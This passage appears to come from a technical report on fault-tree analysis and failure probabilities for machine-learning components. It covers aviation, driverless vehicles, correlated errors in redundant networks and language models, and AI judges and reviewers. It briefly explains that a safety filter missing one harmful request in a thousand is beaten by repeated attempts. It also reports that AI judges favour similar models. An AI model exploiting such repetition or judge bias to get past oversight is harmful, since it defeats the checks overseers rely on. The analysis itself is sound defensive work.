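Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, prove that if every event in a minimal cut set occurred, each one is an actual cause of the top event under the original and updated versions of this definition. In the pump example, the power failure and both pump failures are therefore all causes. Under the modified version, a cause is a minimal set of events that somebody would have had to undo to prevent the failure. In the example, that is the power failure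 together with either pump failure, which is closer to what someone planning repairs needs to know.

The way an analyst draws the tree can change which events count as causes. Suppose the power was dead and the main pump broken, but the backup pump was fine. In the tree $P + AB$, the main pump is not a cause, because the AND gate above it never became true. In the equivalent tree $(A + P)(B + P)$, every gate between the main pump and the top event is true, so the original definition counts the pump as a cause. The updated definition does not, but it can still give different answers for equivalent trees in other cases. Caltais and colleagues consider such differences reasonable, because a gate may stand for a real subsystem that somebody could change separately.

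Rewriting the tree as a list of minimal cut sets before naming causes keeps the answer from depending on how the tree was drawn. Caltais and colleagues show that, under both the original and updated definitions, the causes are then exactly the basic events in the cut sets that occurred.

Under the theorem, the insufficiency, the triggering condition and the driver's late reaction are all actual causes of the crash with $T = ICN$, so "the network caused the crash" is incomplete. The theorem does not rank these causes or assign blame. It also assumes that the tree is correct, so if $I$ and $C$ describe the same missed detection, it will count one fact as two causes.

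### A hospital's fault tree

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) presents a fault tree for a hospital where a model looks for tumours in scans and physicians decide on treatment. The top event is that a patient receives the wrong treatment, because the prescription was wrong or because staff administered the treatment wrongly. The prescription can be wrong because the model's output is wrong AND the physicians do not notice.

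That AND gate is the most useful part of the tree. In a separate table of risks, the researchers scored each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplied the scores. A model that lacks robustness scored highest, at $3 \times 8 \times 10 = 240$, twice the next highest. The tree shows that a good check by the physicians could stop these errors whatever their cause, but also that this check is the only thing between a wrong output and a wrong prescription. Mercolli and colleagues warn against relying on a single safeguard.

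Neither the gate nor the scores show how good the check is. Physicians who have come to trust the model may look less carefully. Salay and colleagues describe the same danger in drivers who become complacent because they think the car is smarter than it is.

The tree also clearly separates problems with the model from problems elsewhere. Below "wrong output", an OR gate joins two possible causes, a problem with the input and a problem with the model. The input branch lists faults that staff can check, such as a wrong data format or an incomplete transfer. The bus crash shows why such distinctions matter, since investigators using a tree with one box for "perception failed" would have looked at the network when the error was in the tracking.

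The model side of the tree lists only that the model may be unsuitable for the task or may perform worse than expected. Neither explains why it missed a particular tumour, but these boxes look as finished as "wrong data format", so a reader may take the whole tree as an explanation. A diamond would at least mark the model as unexplained. The analyst can write next to it which scanners, patients and kinds of tumour the tests covered, and how often the model was wrong.

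## Putting a probability on a neural network's failure

To calculate the probability of a fault tree's top event, an analyst needs a probability for the network's failure, even if the tree leaves that failure undeveloped. For a pump, the figure comes from records of how often similar pumps break. Aviation has numerical limits for most failures but deliberately gives software no such figure, so it is not obvious what probability to assign to a neural network's failure.

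### Why aircraft software has no failure probability

Aviation regulators tolerate lower probabilities for failures with worse effects. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, the limit is about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains this limit using a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 potentially catastrophic failures. To keep the expected number of such failures over the fleet's life to about one, each of these 100 potential failures can have a probability of only about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

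Engineers check hardware against these limits, but for software they follow guidelines that list objectives for reviews, tests and documents. In the version Rushby describes, software had to meet 66 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic and 28 if its failure would have only minor effects. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's current guidance, still covers this kind of development assurance and the calculation of probabilities per flight hour in separate sections.

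The limits are rates of failure, but the objectives are all about correctness, and it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum. One answer is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If a program has probability $q$ of being imperfect, and an imperfect program has probability $r$ of failing on a given occasion, the overall probability of failure on that occasion is $qr$, which cannot exceed $q$. Engineers who check the program more thoroughly have reason to believe that $q$ is smaller.

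This works for a program that may well be perfect. But a network that recognises objects in camera images almost certainly gets some images wrong, so $q$ is close to 1 and the probability of failure depends mainly on $r$, the number that the guidelines avoid.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) warn that existing standards may not be adequate for AI. They build their safety argument around intent, correctness and innocuity rather than a probability of failure. Roughly, the specification has to capture what people need, the component has to meet it, and anything else the component does must be harmless. An argument of this kind still has to address error rates, because it has to connect a network's accuracy to the hazards of the whole aircraft.

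### Adding up the inputs that a network gets wrong

Pai defines the probability of failure through the inputs. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the next input is $x$, and let $e(x)$ be 1 if the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x e(x)\,P(x).$$

Whether a network fails on a given input is fixed once training ends, so its overall failure probability can change only if the mixture of inputs changes. Suppose a sign detector fails on every image with the sun directly behind the sign and on no others. Its failure probability is 0.01 at an airport where such images make up 1% of the total, and 0.08 at an airport where they make up 8%, even though the weights are the same. A failure probability is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs.

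For a classifier with two possible answers, Pai proves that this probability equals the generalisation error, the average penalty that a network incurs on new inputs. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the average over inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ is

$$\sum_{x,y} e(x)\,P(x,y) = \sum_x e(x)\sum_y P(x,y) = \sum_x e(x)\,P(x).$$

This is useful because developers already estimate the generalisation error whenever they test a network on data it has not seen. The test error rate is an estimate of the failure probability, provided that each kind of input is as common in the test data as it is in use.

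Pai acknowledges that aviation's recommended practice for fault trees considers only hardware failures as basic events, but replies, correctly, that the arithmetic works with probabilities from any source. Analysts in other industries do something similar. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023) contains a fault tree for a driverless freight train. The tree's top event is that the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. It lists sensor failures and systematic perception errors as separate causes, and the argument that the systematic errors are rare enough relies partly on tests.

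### The No Entry sign example

Pai's example, the "No Entry" sign warning for taxiing aircraft, comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour. A fault tree based on this limit gives a maximum probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight for missed detections. Halving that figure gives 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, assuming an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs.

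At the maximum taxi speed of 15.43 metres per second, the network has about 1.2 seconds to find a sign. The camera must pick up the sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s², which leaves 19 metres for detection. The system examines 12 images in those 1.2 seconds and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

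If each image has a 0.1 chance of being a miss, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of failure is

$$\sum_{m=7}^{12}\binom{12}{m}\,0.1^{m}\,0.9^{12-m} \approx 0.00005,$$

or 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. At this threshold the miss rate could rise to about 0.124 before the system used up the whole budget. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

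Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson distribution, which normally describes rare events with no fixed maximum number, but here there can be at most 12 misses. According to Pai, they acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. They allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 and required five detections. With those values, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the budget.

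Pai's calculation covers only taxi operations where there is a sign. It leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. It also assumes that the camera works normally and that nothing else in view looks like a "No Entry" sign.

### If the images are correlated

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light. If glare hides it in the first image, it will probably hide it in the second. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, so the binomial formula's main condition does not hold.

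Suppose the network still misses 10% of images on average, but some signs are harder than others. Each sign has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1, and the results for its 12 images are independent given that rate. The number of misses then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the results for one sign are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all hits or all misses). With a correlation of 0.2, assumed for illustration, the network's chance of missing a sign in one image rises from 10% to 28% if it has missed the same sign in another.

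With correlation $\rho$, the parameters of the beta distribution are $\alpha = 0.1(1/\rho - 1)$ and $\beta = 0.9(1/\rho - 1)$, so $\rho = 0.2$ gives $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 3.6$. Writing $B$ for the beta function, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{m=7}^{12}\binom{12}{m}\frac{B(m+0.4,\;12-m+3.6)}{B(0.4,\;3.6)} \approx 0.026.$$

| Correlation between images of one sign | Probability that the system fails to confirm it | Compared with the budget of 0.02% |
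|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | A quarter |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | Just under |
| 0.02 | 0.044% | Twice |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 130 times |
| 1 | 10% | 500 times |

The average number of misses per sign is 1.2 in every row. With a correlation of 0.2, more signs have no misses (54% instead of 28%), but the misses are concentrated on the remaining signs. The chance of missing all 12 images, about 2.2 in 10,000, alone exceeds the budget. To meet the budget with this correlation, the network could miss only about 1.4 images in 1,000 instead of 100.

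Pai replies that engineers may use the binomial model to set requirements but not to verify them. For verification, they must test the finished component on realistic sequences of correlated images. One of Pai's requirements is the budget itself, so a component that passes every requirement in such tests is within the budget, whatever the correlation. This answers the objection as far as verification goes. But the 0.1 requirement for single images is much weaker than it appears, because a network can meet it and still exceed the budget 130 times over. An investigator who finds a figure like 5 in 100,000 in a safety file should check whether it was measured on whole sequences or calculated from single images.

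Other analyses make the same assumption with less caution. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, draw a fault tree for a car's emergency braking and treat successive results as independent. They admit this is not strictly true, but point out that their networks do not use earlier results to compute later ones. That is a weak defence because the correlation comes from the images, so it would exist even if the network had no memory.

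Independence also matters when analysts estimate accident rates from the network's error rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates a car's collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a traffic situation where an error would cause a collision. Using German motorway data, it finds that averaging a million hours between collisions requires an error rate below 1 in 100,000. The model treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, but fog, for example, could make both more likely.

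Suppose 10% of driving is in fog, where errors are ten times as common and dangerous situations three times as common as in clear weather. Multiplying the average error rate by the average rate of dangerous situations then gives 58% of the true collision rate. Oboril and colleagues let analysts divide the driving into types and speed ranges and multiply within each one, which corrects this underestimate if fog is one of the types.

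### How much testing a number needs

Pai also works out how many test images engineers need to check the network's error on single images. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample is likely to be from the true average. To have a chance of at most $\delta$ that the measured error is off by more than $\epsilon$, engineers need

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

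independent samples. Pai sets $\delta$ to 0.001 and $\epsilon$ to 0.012, half the distance between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the maximum of 0.124. The result is 26,393 samples. Halving $\epsilon$ would quadruple it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative sample size because it holds for any distribution. For a miss rate near 0.1, a normal approximation gives about 6,800 samples for the same tolerance. Correlation between images increases the number needed. At an intraclass correlation of 0.2, 12 images of one sign provide only about as much information about the miss rate as four independent images. A folder of 26,393 video frames may therefore provide far less evidence than the same number of independent images.

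To test the budget directly, each trial must be a whole approach to a sign. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$, so $3/p$ trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the failure probability is below $p$. For a budget of 2 in 10,000, that means about 15,000 approaches in varied conditions with no failure to confirm the sign. If there is one failure, the same claim requires about 23,700 approaches in total.

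Such a test is expensive but possible for minor failures, and infeasible for catastrophic ones. Supporting a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, 300 times the flying time of the whole fleet in Rushby's example. Support for a rate that low has to come from something other than testing the learned component alone, as it does for any other software. One option is to design the system so that a single error cannot cause the accident, for example by adding a second detector, although different models often make the same mistakes.

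### Weighting the results by how people use the system

A test set rarely has the same mixture of inputs as real use. Developers often include as many examples of rare categories as of common ones so that the network learns them all. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, correct for this with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Their method has four steps:

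1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from operational data how often an input falls into each cell.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell to estimate how often it is wrong there.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by how often inputs fall into it, and add up the results.

This is Pai's sum with cells in place of single inputs. If the mixture of inputs changes but the network does not, analysts only have to repeat the second and fourth steps. The researchers also use fault trees to work out how low the total has to be for a given system.

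The third step is the weak point because most cells contain no labelled data. For an empty cell, Dong and colleagues run the network on random inputs and take its most common answer as correct. If the network is wrong about most of a cell, the method counts the cell as mostly right. They state this assumption and six others. The results for three artificial datasets of points in a square, simple enough to cover completely with cells, suggest that the assumptions matter.

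| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

All three estimates are below the error on test data, and the gap is largest where data were sparse and empty cells were presumably most common. The estimates may be lower only because the test data had a different mixture of inputs from the profile. The upper bounds are very close to the estimates because they include only sampling uncertainty, not the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

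For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to their main features, estimate the profile there, and test only a sample of cells.

### Numbers from expert judgement

Some failure probabilities can't be measured by testing, because nobody can collect 15,000 independent trials of a general-purpose model helping to cause a disaster. Experts can estimate them using probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to combine event trees and fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method to AI. In their version, assessors choose a band for each risk, typically one order of magnitude wide, instead of a single number, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice.

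Bands show uncertainty better than a single figure like 3.7%, but they widen quickly when analysts multiply them. Suppose an accident requires three steps and experts put the probability of each at between 1% and 10%. Even if the steps are independent, the probability of the accident is anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Multiplying only the middle values of the bands gives a single figure that looks precise and hides this range.

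The estimates also depend on which failures the experts have thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can find ways to fail that its designers did not anticipate, and compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. That comparison fits a model that learns or acts over long periods better than it fits a frozen image classifier. For both kinds of model, analysts should mark in the fault tree which probabilities come from measurement and which from judgment, because readers cannot tell from the numbers alone.

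### When a number stops being valid

Distribution shift changes $P(x)$ in Pai's sum, as when the sun is behind the sign more often. Pai recommends stating how long the mixture of inputs is likely to stay stable, and using the failure probability only for that period. Seasons, new airports and a replacement camera are all reasons to measure again. (Analysts can also update a probability continuously as results come in, for example with a Bayesian network.)

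A model update changes $e(x)$, the list of inputs that the network gets wrong. A new version may have a lower average error and still fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Wisakanto and colleagues mention both new releases and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Changes to the software around the network matter just as much. If an engineer raises the number of detections needed to confirm a sign from six to eight, the failure probability given by the binomial formula rises from 0.005% to 0.4%.

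The average failure probability does not apply to an adversary's inputs, because the sum weights each error by how often the input occurs naturally. An attacker who knows one input that fools the network can send it every time, so the failure probability for that attacker's inputs is 1, however small the average is. An attacker who only guesses can still succeed through repetition. If a filter lets through one harmful request in a thousand at random, a person who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

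### What a rate can explain about one accident

Suppose an aircraft passes a "No Entry" sign without an alert and hits a vehicle. The safety file gives the probability of a missing alert as 5 in 100,000, which is how often the camera was expected to take a set of images that would cause this failure. That probability does not explain the accident, because the failure was certain once the camera had taken the 12 images.

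An investigator can still use the figure to detect a problem with the safety file. If the figure is right, the expected number of missed signs in the first 1,000 taxi operations is 0.05, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 50,000. If the system has missed three, the investigator should suspect the figure and look for correlated images, a different mixture of inputs or a fault in the camera. A single miss has a chance of about 5% and is much weaker evidence, particularly since people investigate because a miss occurred.

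Rates for different conditions are more informative than an overall rate. One example is the detector that misses 30% of cyclists with large loads and 2% of other cyclists. If the two groups are otherwise alike, and a load never makes a cyclist easier to detect, about 28 of every 30 misses among the loaded cyclists would not have happened without the load. If the detector missed a particular cyclist carrying a ladder, there is therefore about a 93% probability that the load was a cause. But that probability applies to loaded cyclists in general, and this one may also have been riding at dusk. If the recorded frames survive, running the detector on them with the ladder removed gives better evidence about this cyclist than any rate.

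## Redundant models that fail together

Testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure probabilities that some systems need, so designers often add a second model and set up the system to fail only if both models are wrong. In a fault tree, the two errors become inputs to an AND gate. If each model is wrong on 1% of inputs, multiplying the rates gives a system failure rate of 0.01%. That figure is right only if the models err independently, and similar models rarely do.

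### How correlation changes the AND gate

Let $p$ be the probability that each model is wrong. Let $r$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same inputs. By definition,

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2}{p(1-p)},$$

and therefore

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.6$, this is 0.0001 + 0.00594, or about 0.6%, which is 60 times the product. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives about twice the product. At $r = 0.6$, the second term makes up 98% of the result, so even if an analyst has measured $p$ carefully, the result depends heavily on the value they assumed for $r$.

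Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for unequal error rates:

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is, however correlated their errors are. If one model errs on 10% of inputs and the other on 5%, both err on 0.5% of inputs when their errors are independent, and on at most 5% in any case. An analyst with no data on joint errors can use the smaller error rate as a worst case, which assumes that the weaker model catches none of the better model's errors.

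The formula also helps after an accident in which both models were wrong. With $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.6$, the models fail together on about 60 inputs in 10,000, compared with one if they were independent. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the investigator should first look for something the models share.

### The beta factor and hard inputs

Engineers had the same problem with identical pumps and valves, and since the 1970s they have often handled it with a beta factor. This is the fraction $\beta$ of a part's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. For two identical parts,

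$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the result is about 0.0011, eleven times the product. When $p$ is small, $\beta$ and $r$ are nearly equal. Analysts commonly use $\beta$ values between 0.01 and 0.1 for hardware, so anyone who uses one of those for two similar networks will probably greatly underestimate how often they fail together.

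The beta factor works well for a dead power supply, which stops both pumps every time. It works less well for networks, because one network may fail on a foggy image when the other doesn't. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a better account of shared failures in 1985, for programs written by separate teams from one specification. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, sums up their explanation as "some inputs are hard for everyone".

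Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. The average of $\theta$ over all inputs is $p$, the failure probability of a single program. Two teams that never communicate both fail on input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the product of their individual failure probabilities would imply, even though the teams worked independently.

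Suppose that 98% of inputs never cause a failure and that half of all programs fail on each of the remaining 2%, the hard inputs. A single program then fails on 1% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 2% × 0.5² = 0.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between their failures. A majority vote among three programs doesn't help here. On a hard input, at least two of the three are wrong half the time, so the vote also fails on 1% of inputs. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, the vote would fail more often than a single program.

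### Programs written separately

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million random tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

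Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs. Of these, 48 passed all 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random tests. On 429 of these, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents had written them in different languages.

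Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from the specification's ambiguous definition of an angle.

Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they conclude that redundancy with coding agents is useful in practice. However, the average combines two very different effects. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, which contributes 218 to the average of 387, but almost any two other programs outvote it.

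Voting protected well against errors peculiar to one program but hardly at all against the remaining failures, which many programs shared. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a program picked at random has a 38% chance of containing this error. With three programs picked at random, there is a 31% chance that at least two contain it, in which case the vote fails on all 419 inputs.

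*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 12 language models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Average reliability rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three programs voting and 91% with five. The gain was less than half what independent failures would have produced, and about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup would be most useful.

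Groups drawn from a single model were still more reliable, at 94% with five votes against 91% for mixed groups. This may be because strong models got more programs past the entry tests. Replacing a strong model with a weaker one to add diversity may therefore make a group less reliable overall.

### Networks and language models

Learned components have no program text to search for a shared mistake, but researchers can still count joint errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, trained pairs of small image networks. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58. Also giving them different architectures and methods of setting the initial weights made no further difference. On small colour photographs,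 the correlation fell from about 0.74 to 0.65.

These networks misclassified about 10% of the letters and a third of the photographs, so the figures may not apply to a detector that makes one error per thousand images. They still show that training models separately is weak evidence that they will fail independently.

The researchers also tried training two networks to make different mistakes. A strong enough penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. By the formula above, the two networks would both be wrong on roughly twice as many letters as before. A mild penalty worked better and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

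*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on the second leaderboard, between models with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities.

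This 60% is how often the models give the same wrong answer when both err. The correlation $r$ describes how often both err in the first place. A system that raises an alarm when two models disagree depends on both quantities. If $p = 0.01$, $r = 0.6$ and the models agree on 60% of their joint errors, the system misses an error on 0.604% × 0.6, or about 0.36%, of inputs. With independent errors and random wrong answers, the figure would be 0.003%, more than a hundred times lower.

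Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and its cause remains unclear.

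All nine models that Goel and colleagues tested as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted the same false claim. They tested 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations with simple classifiers called linear probes. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose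 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This is partly because these models were wrong about a fifth of the time, so the $p^2$ term was large and correlation mattered less. For two models with $p = 0.01$, the same drop in correlation would cut joint failures by about 27%, but they would still fail together on 0.27% of inputs, 27 times the rate if their failures were independent.

When probes replaced the models' text answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the drop came from better accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

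### When a second model still pays

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) have different weaknesses, and this is a better reason to expect different errors than a new architecture or training run. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to such cases in 1989. If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ describe how hard an input is for two different methods, then

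$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance can be zero, or even negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The networks' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. Combining the networks raised accuracy from an average of 75% to 89%, whereas combining five networks that all saw the same image of a letter raised it only from 91% to 92%. They caution that these views are much more alike than a camera and a radar, so real sensors may do better. But different sensors can still share causes of failure. Heavy fog affects both cameras and lidar, and two detectors trained on labels from the same annotators can inherit the same omissions.

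A second model can be worth adding even when its failures are correlated with the first's. With $p = 0.01$ and a correlation of 0.6, it cuts failures from 1% to 0.6%, and with a correlation of 0.25 it cuts them to 0.26%. Halving both models' error rates helps about as much as halving the correlation. From $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.6$, either change brings joint failures down to about 0.3%, so a designer can choose whichever is easier. The second model also adds false alarms, because a car that brakes when either detector reports an obstacle will brake when either one is wrong.

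Redundancy is much less useful as a way to avoid testing. Suppose a designer wants to show that two models fail together on fewer than one input in a million. Testing the pair directly takes about three million inputs without a joint failure. If the models were known to be independent, the designer would only need to show that each errs less than once in a thousand inputs, which takes a few thousand inputs per model. But Gottschalk and colleagues point out that the designer would first have to show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. By their formula, this takes nearly four million inputs, more than testing the pair directly.

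### Finding the shared cause and drawing it

An analyst can start by listing everything the two channels have in common. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, lists five ways to make learned components differ: training data, type of model, software framework, inputs and hardware. Each protects against different faults; separate hardware, for example, does not protect against a corrupted training set. Systems built on language models need further entries.

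| What the channels share | How one fault can reach both | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Annotators left out partly hidden pedestrians | Data from another source, labelled by other people |
| Base model | Both inherit a blind spot from the same pretrained model | Models with separate origins |
| Specification | Both apply the same wrong definition | A fresh reading of the original documents |
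| Retrieved evidence | Both read the same outdated page | Evidence that does not trace back to the same source |
| Tools, software and hardware | A faulty library changes both outputs | Different tools, frameworks or machines |
| Sensor | Glare hides the object from both | A different type of sensor |

A shared specification is easy to miss because the channels can look very different. Rovai built a data pipeline that compared two public catalogues of satellites and other space objects, and calculated each published number with both a Python program and queries to a graph of the data. Both methods found 932 objects on which the catalogues disagreed about whether the object was still in orbit, but the correct number was about 220. Both had imported the same table of status codes, which wrongly defined codes such as "docked" as meaning that an object was still in orbit.

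Rovai then asked language models to write an independent check of the number. Of the 75 checks they produced, 72 repeated the mistake. When the prompt included the catalogue's definitions, 29 of 30 checks still repeated it.

Shared evidence can make a large panel as fragile as a single reviewer. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) describe five AI reviewers, any three of whom can authorise an action. If three of them rely on the same outdated data feed, that one fault can lead them to authorise something unsafe. He and Yu recommend listing each possible root fault with the reviewers it affects, then finding the smallest number of faults that together affect enough reviewers to authorise an action. They prove that adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals can never raise this number. Their evidence comes from mathematical proofs and simulations, so it does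 not show how often such faults occur in practice.

The list will be incomplete because companies do not always disclose how they built a model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement connecting the two. The next step is therefore to run both channels on the same labelled inputs and count the inputs that both get wrong.

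Suppose each of two models is wrong on 100 of 10,000 inputs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 input. If the analyst instead finds 61 joint errors, the joint failure probability is about 0.61%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.47% to 0.78%. The analyst can enter this figure directly into the fault tree without estimating $r$. The inputs must be separate situations, because successive frames of one scene largely repeat each other. It also helps to count ordinary inputs and edge cases separately, as Nogueira and colleagues did, because an average over mostly easy inputs can hide a high joint error rate on the hard ones.

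Finding no joint errors among 10,000 inputs would not justify multiplying the models' error probabilities either. It supports only the claim that the joint probability is below about 0.03%, which is three times the product. A test can also miss shared errors if its labels contain the same errors. If the same annotators labelled the training and test data and left out the same kinds of pedestrians in both, two detectors that miss those pedestrians will appear to be right.

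For unlabelled inputs, Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

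The last step is to draw the shared cause as its own basic event. Let $A$ and $B$ be the errors that each model makes separately, and $S$ a cause that makes both wrong. As with the two pumps that share a power supply,

$$T = S + AB.$$

If $S$ has a probability of 0.6% and each model's separate errors have a probability of 0.4%, then the probability of $T$ is about 0.6%, and almost all of it comes from $S$. Reducing either model's separate errors would barely change it.

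This tree assumes that $S$ always makes both models fail. For a condition that only makes errors more likely, such as low sun, the analyst should put three events under an AND gate: low sun, the first model's error in low sun, and the second model's error in low sun. If low sun occurs in 2% of images and each model then fails independently half the time, the gate gives a 0.5% probability that both fail in low sun. Treating low sun as sufficient would give 2%.

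The causes the analyst identifies will seldom account for all the joint errors. If low sun explains 20 of the 61, the other 41 belong in a separate undeveloped event, "other shared causes", with a probability of 0.41%. Leaving that event out would make the failure look better understood than it is and lower its calculated probability by two thirds. With the event in the tree, an investigator who rules out low sun after an accident can also see that another shared cause is still possible.

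## Linking causes with Bayesian networks and modular or dynamic fault trees

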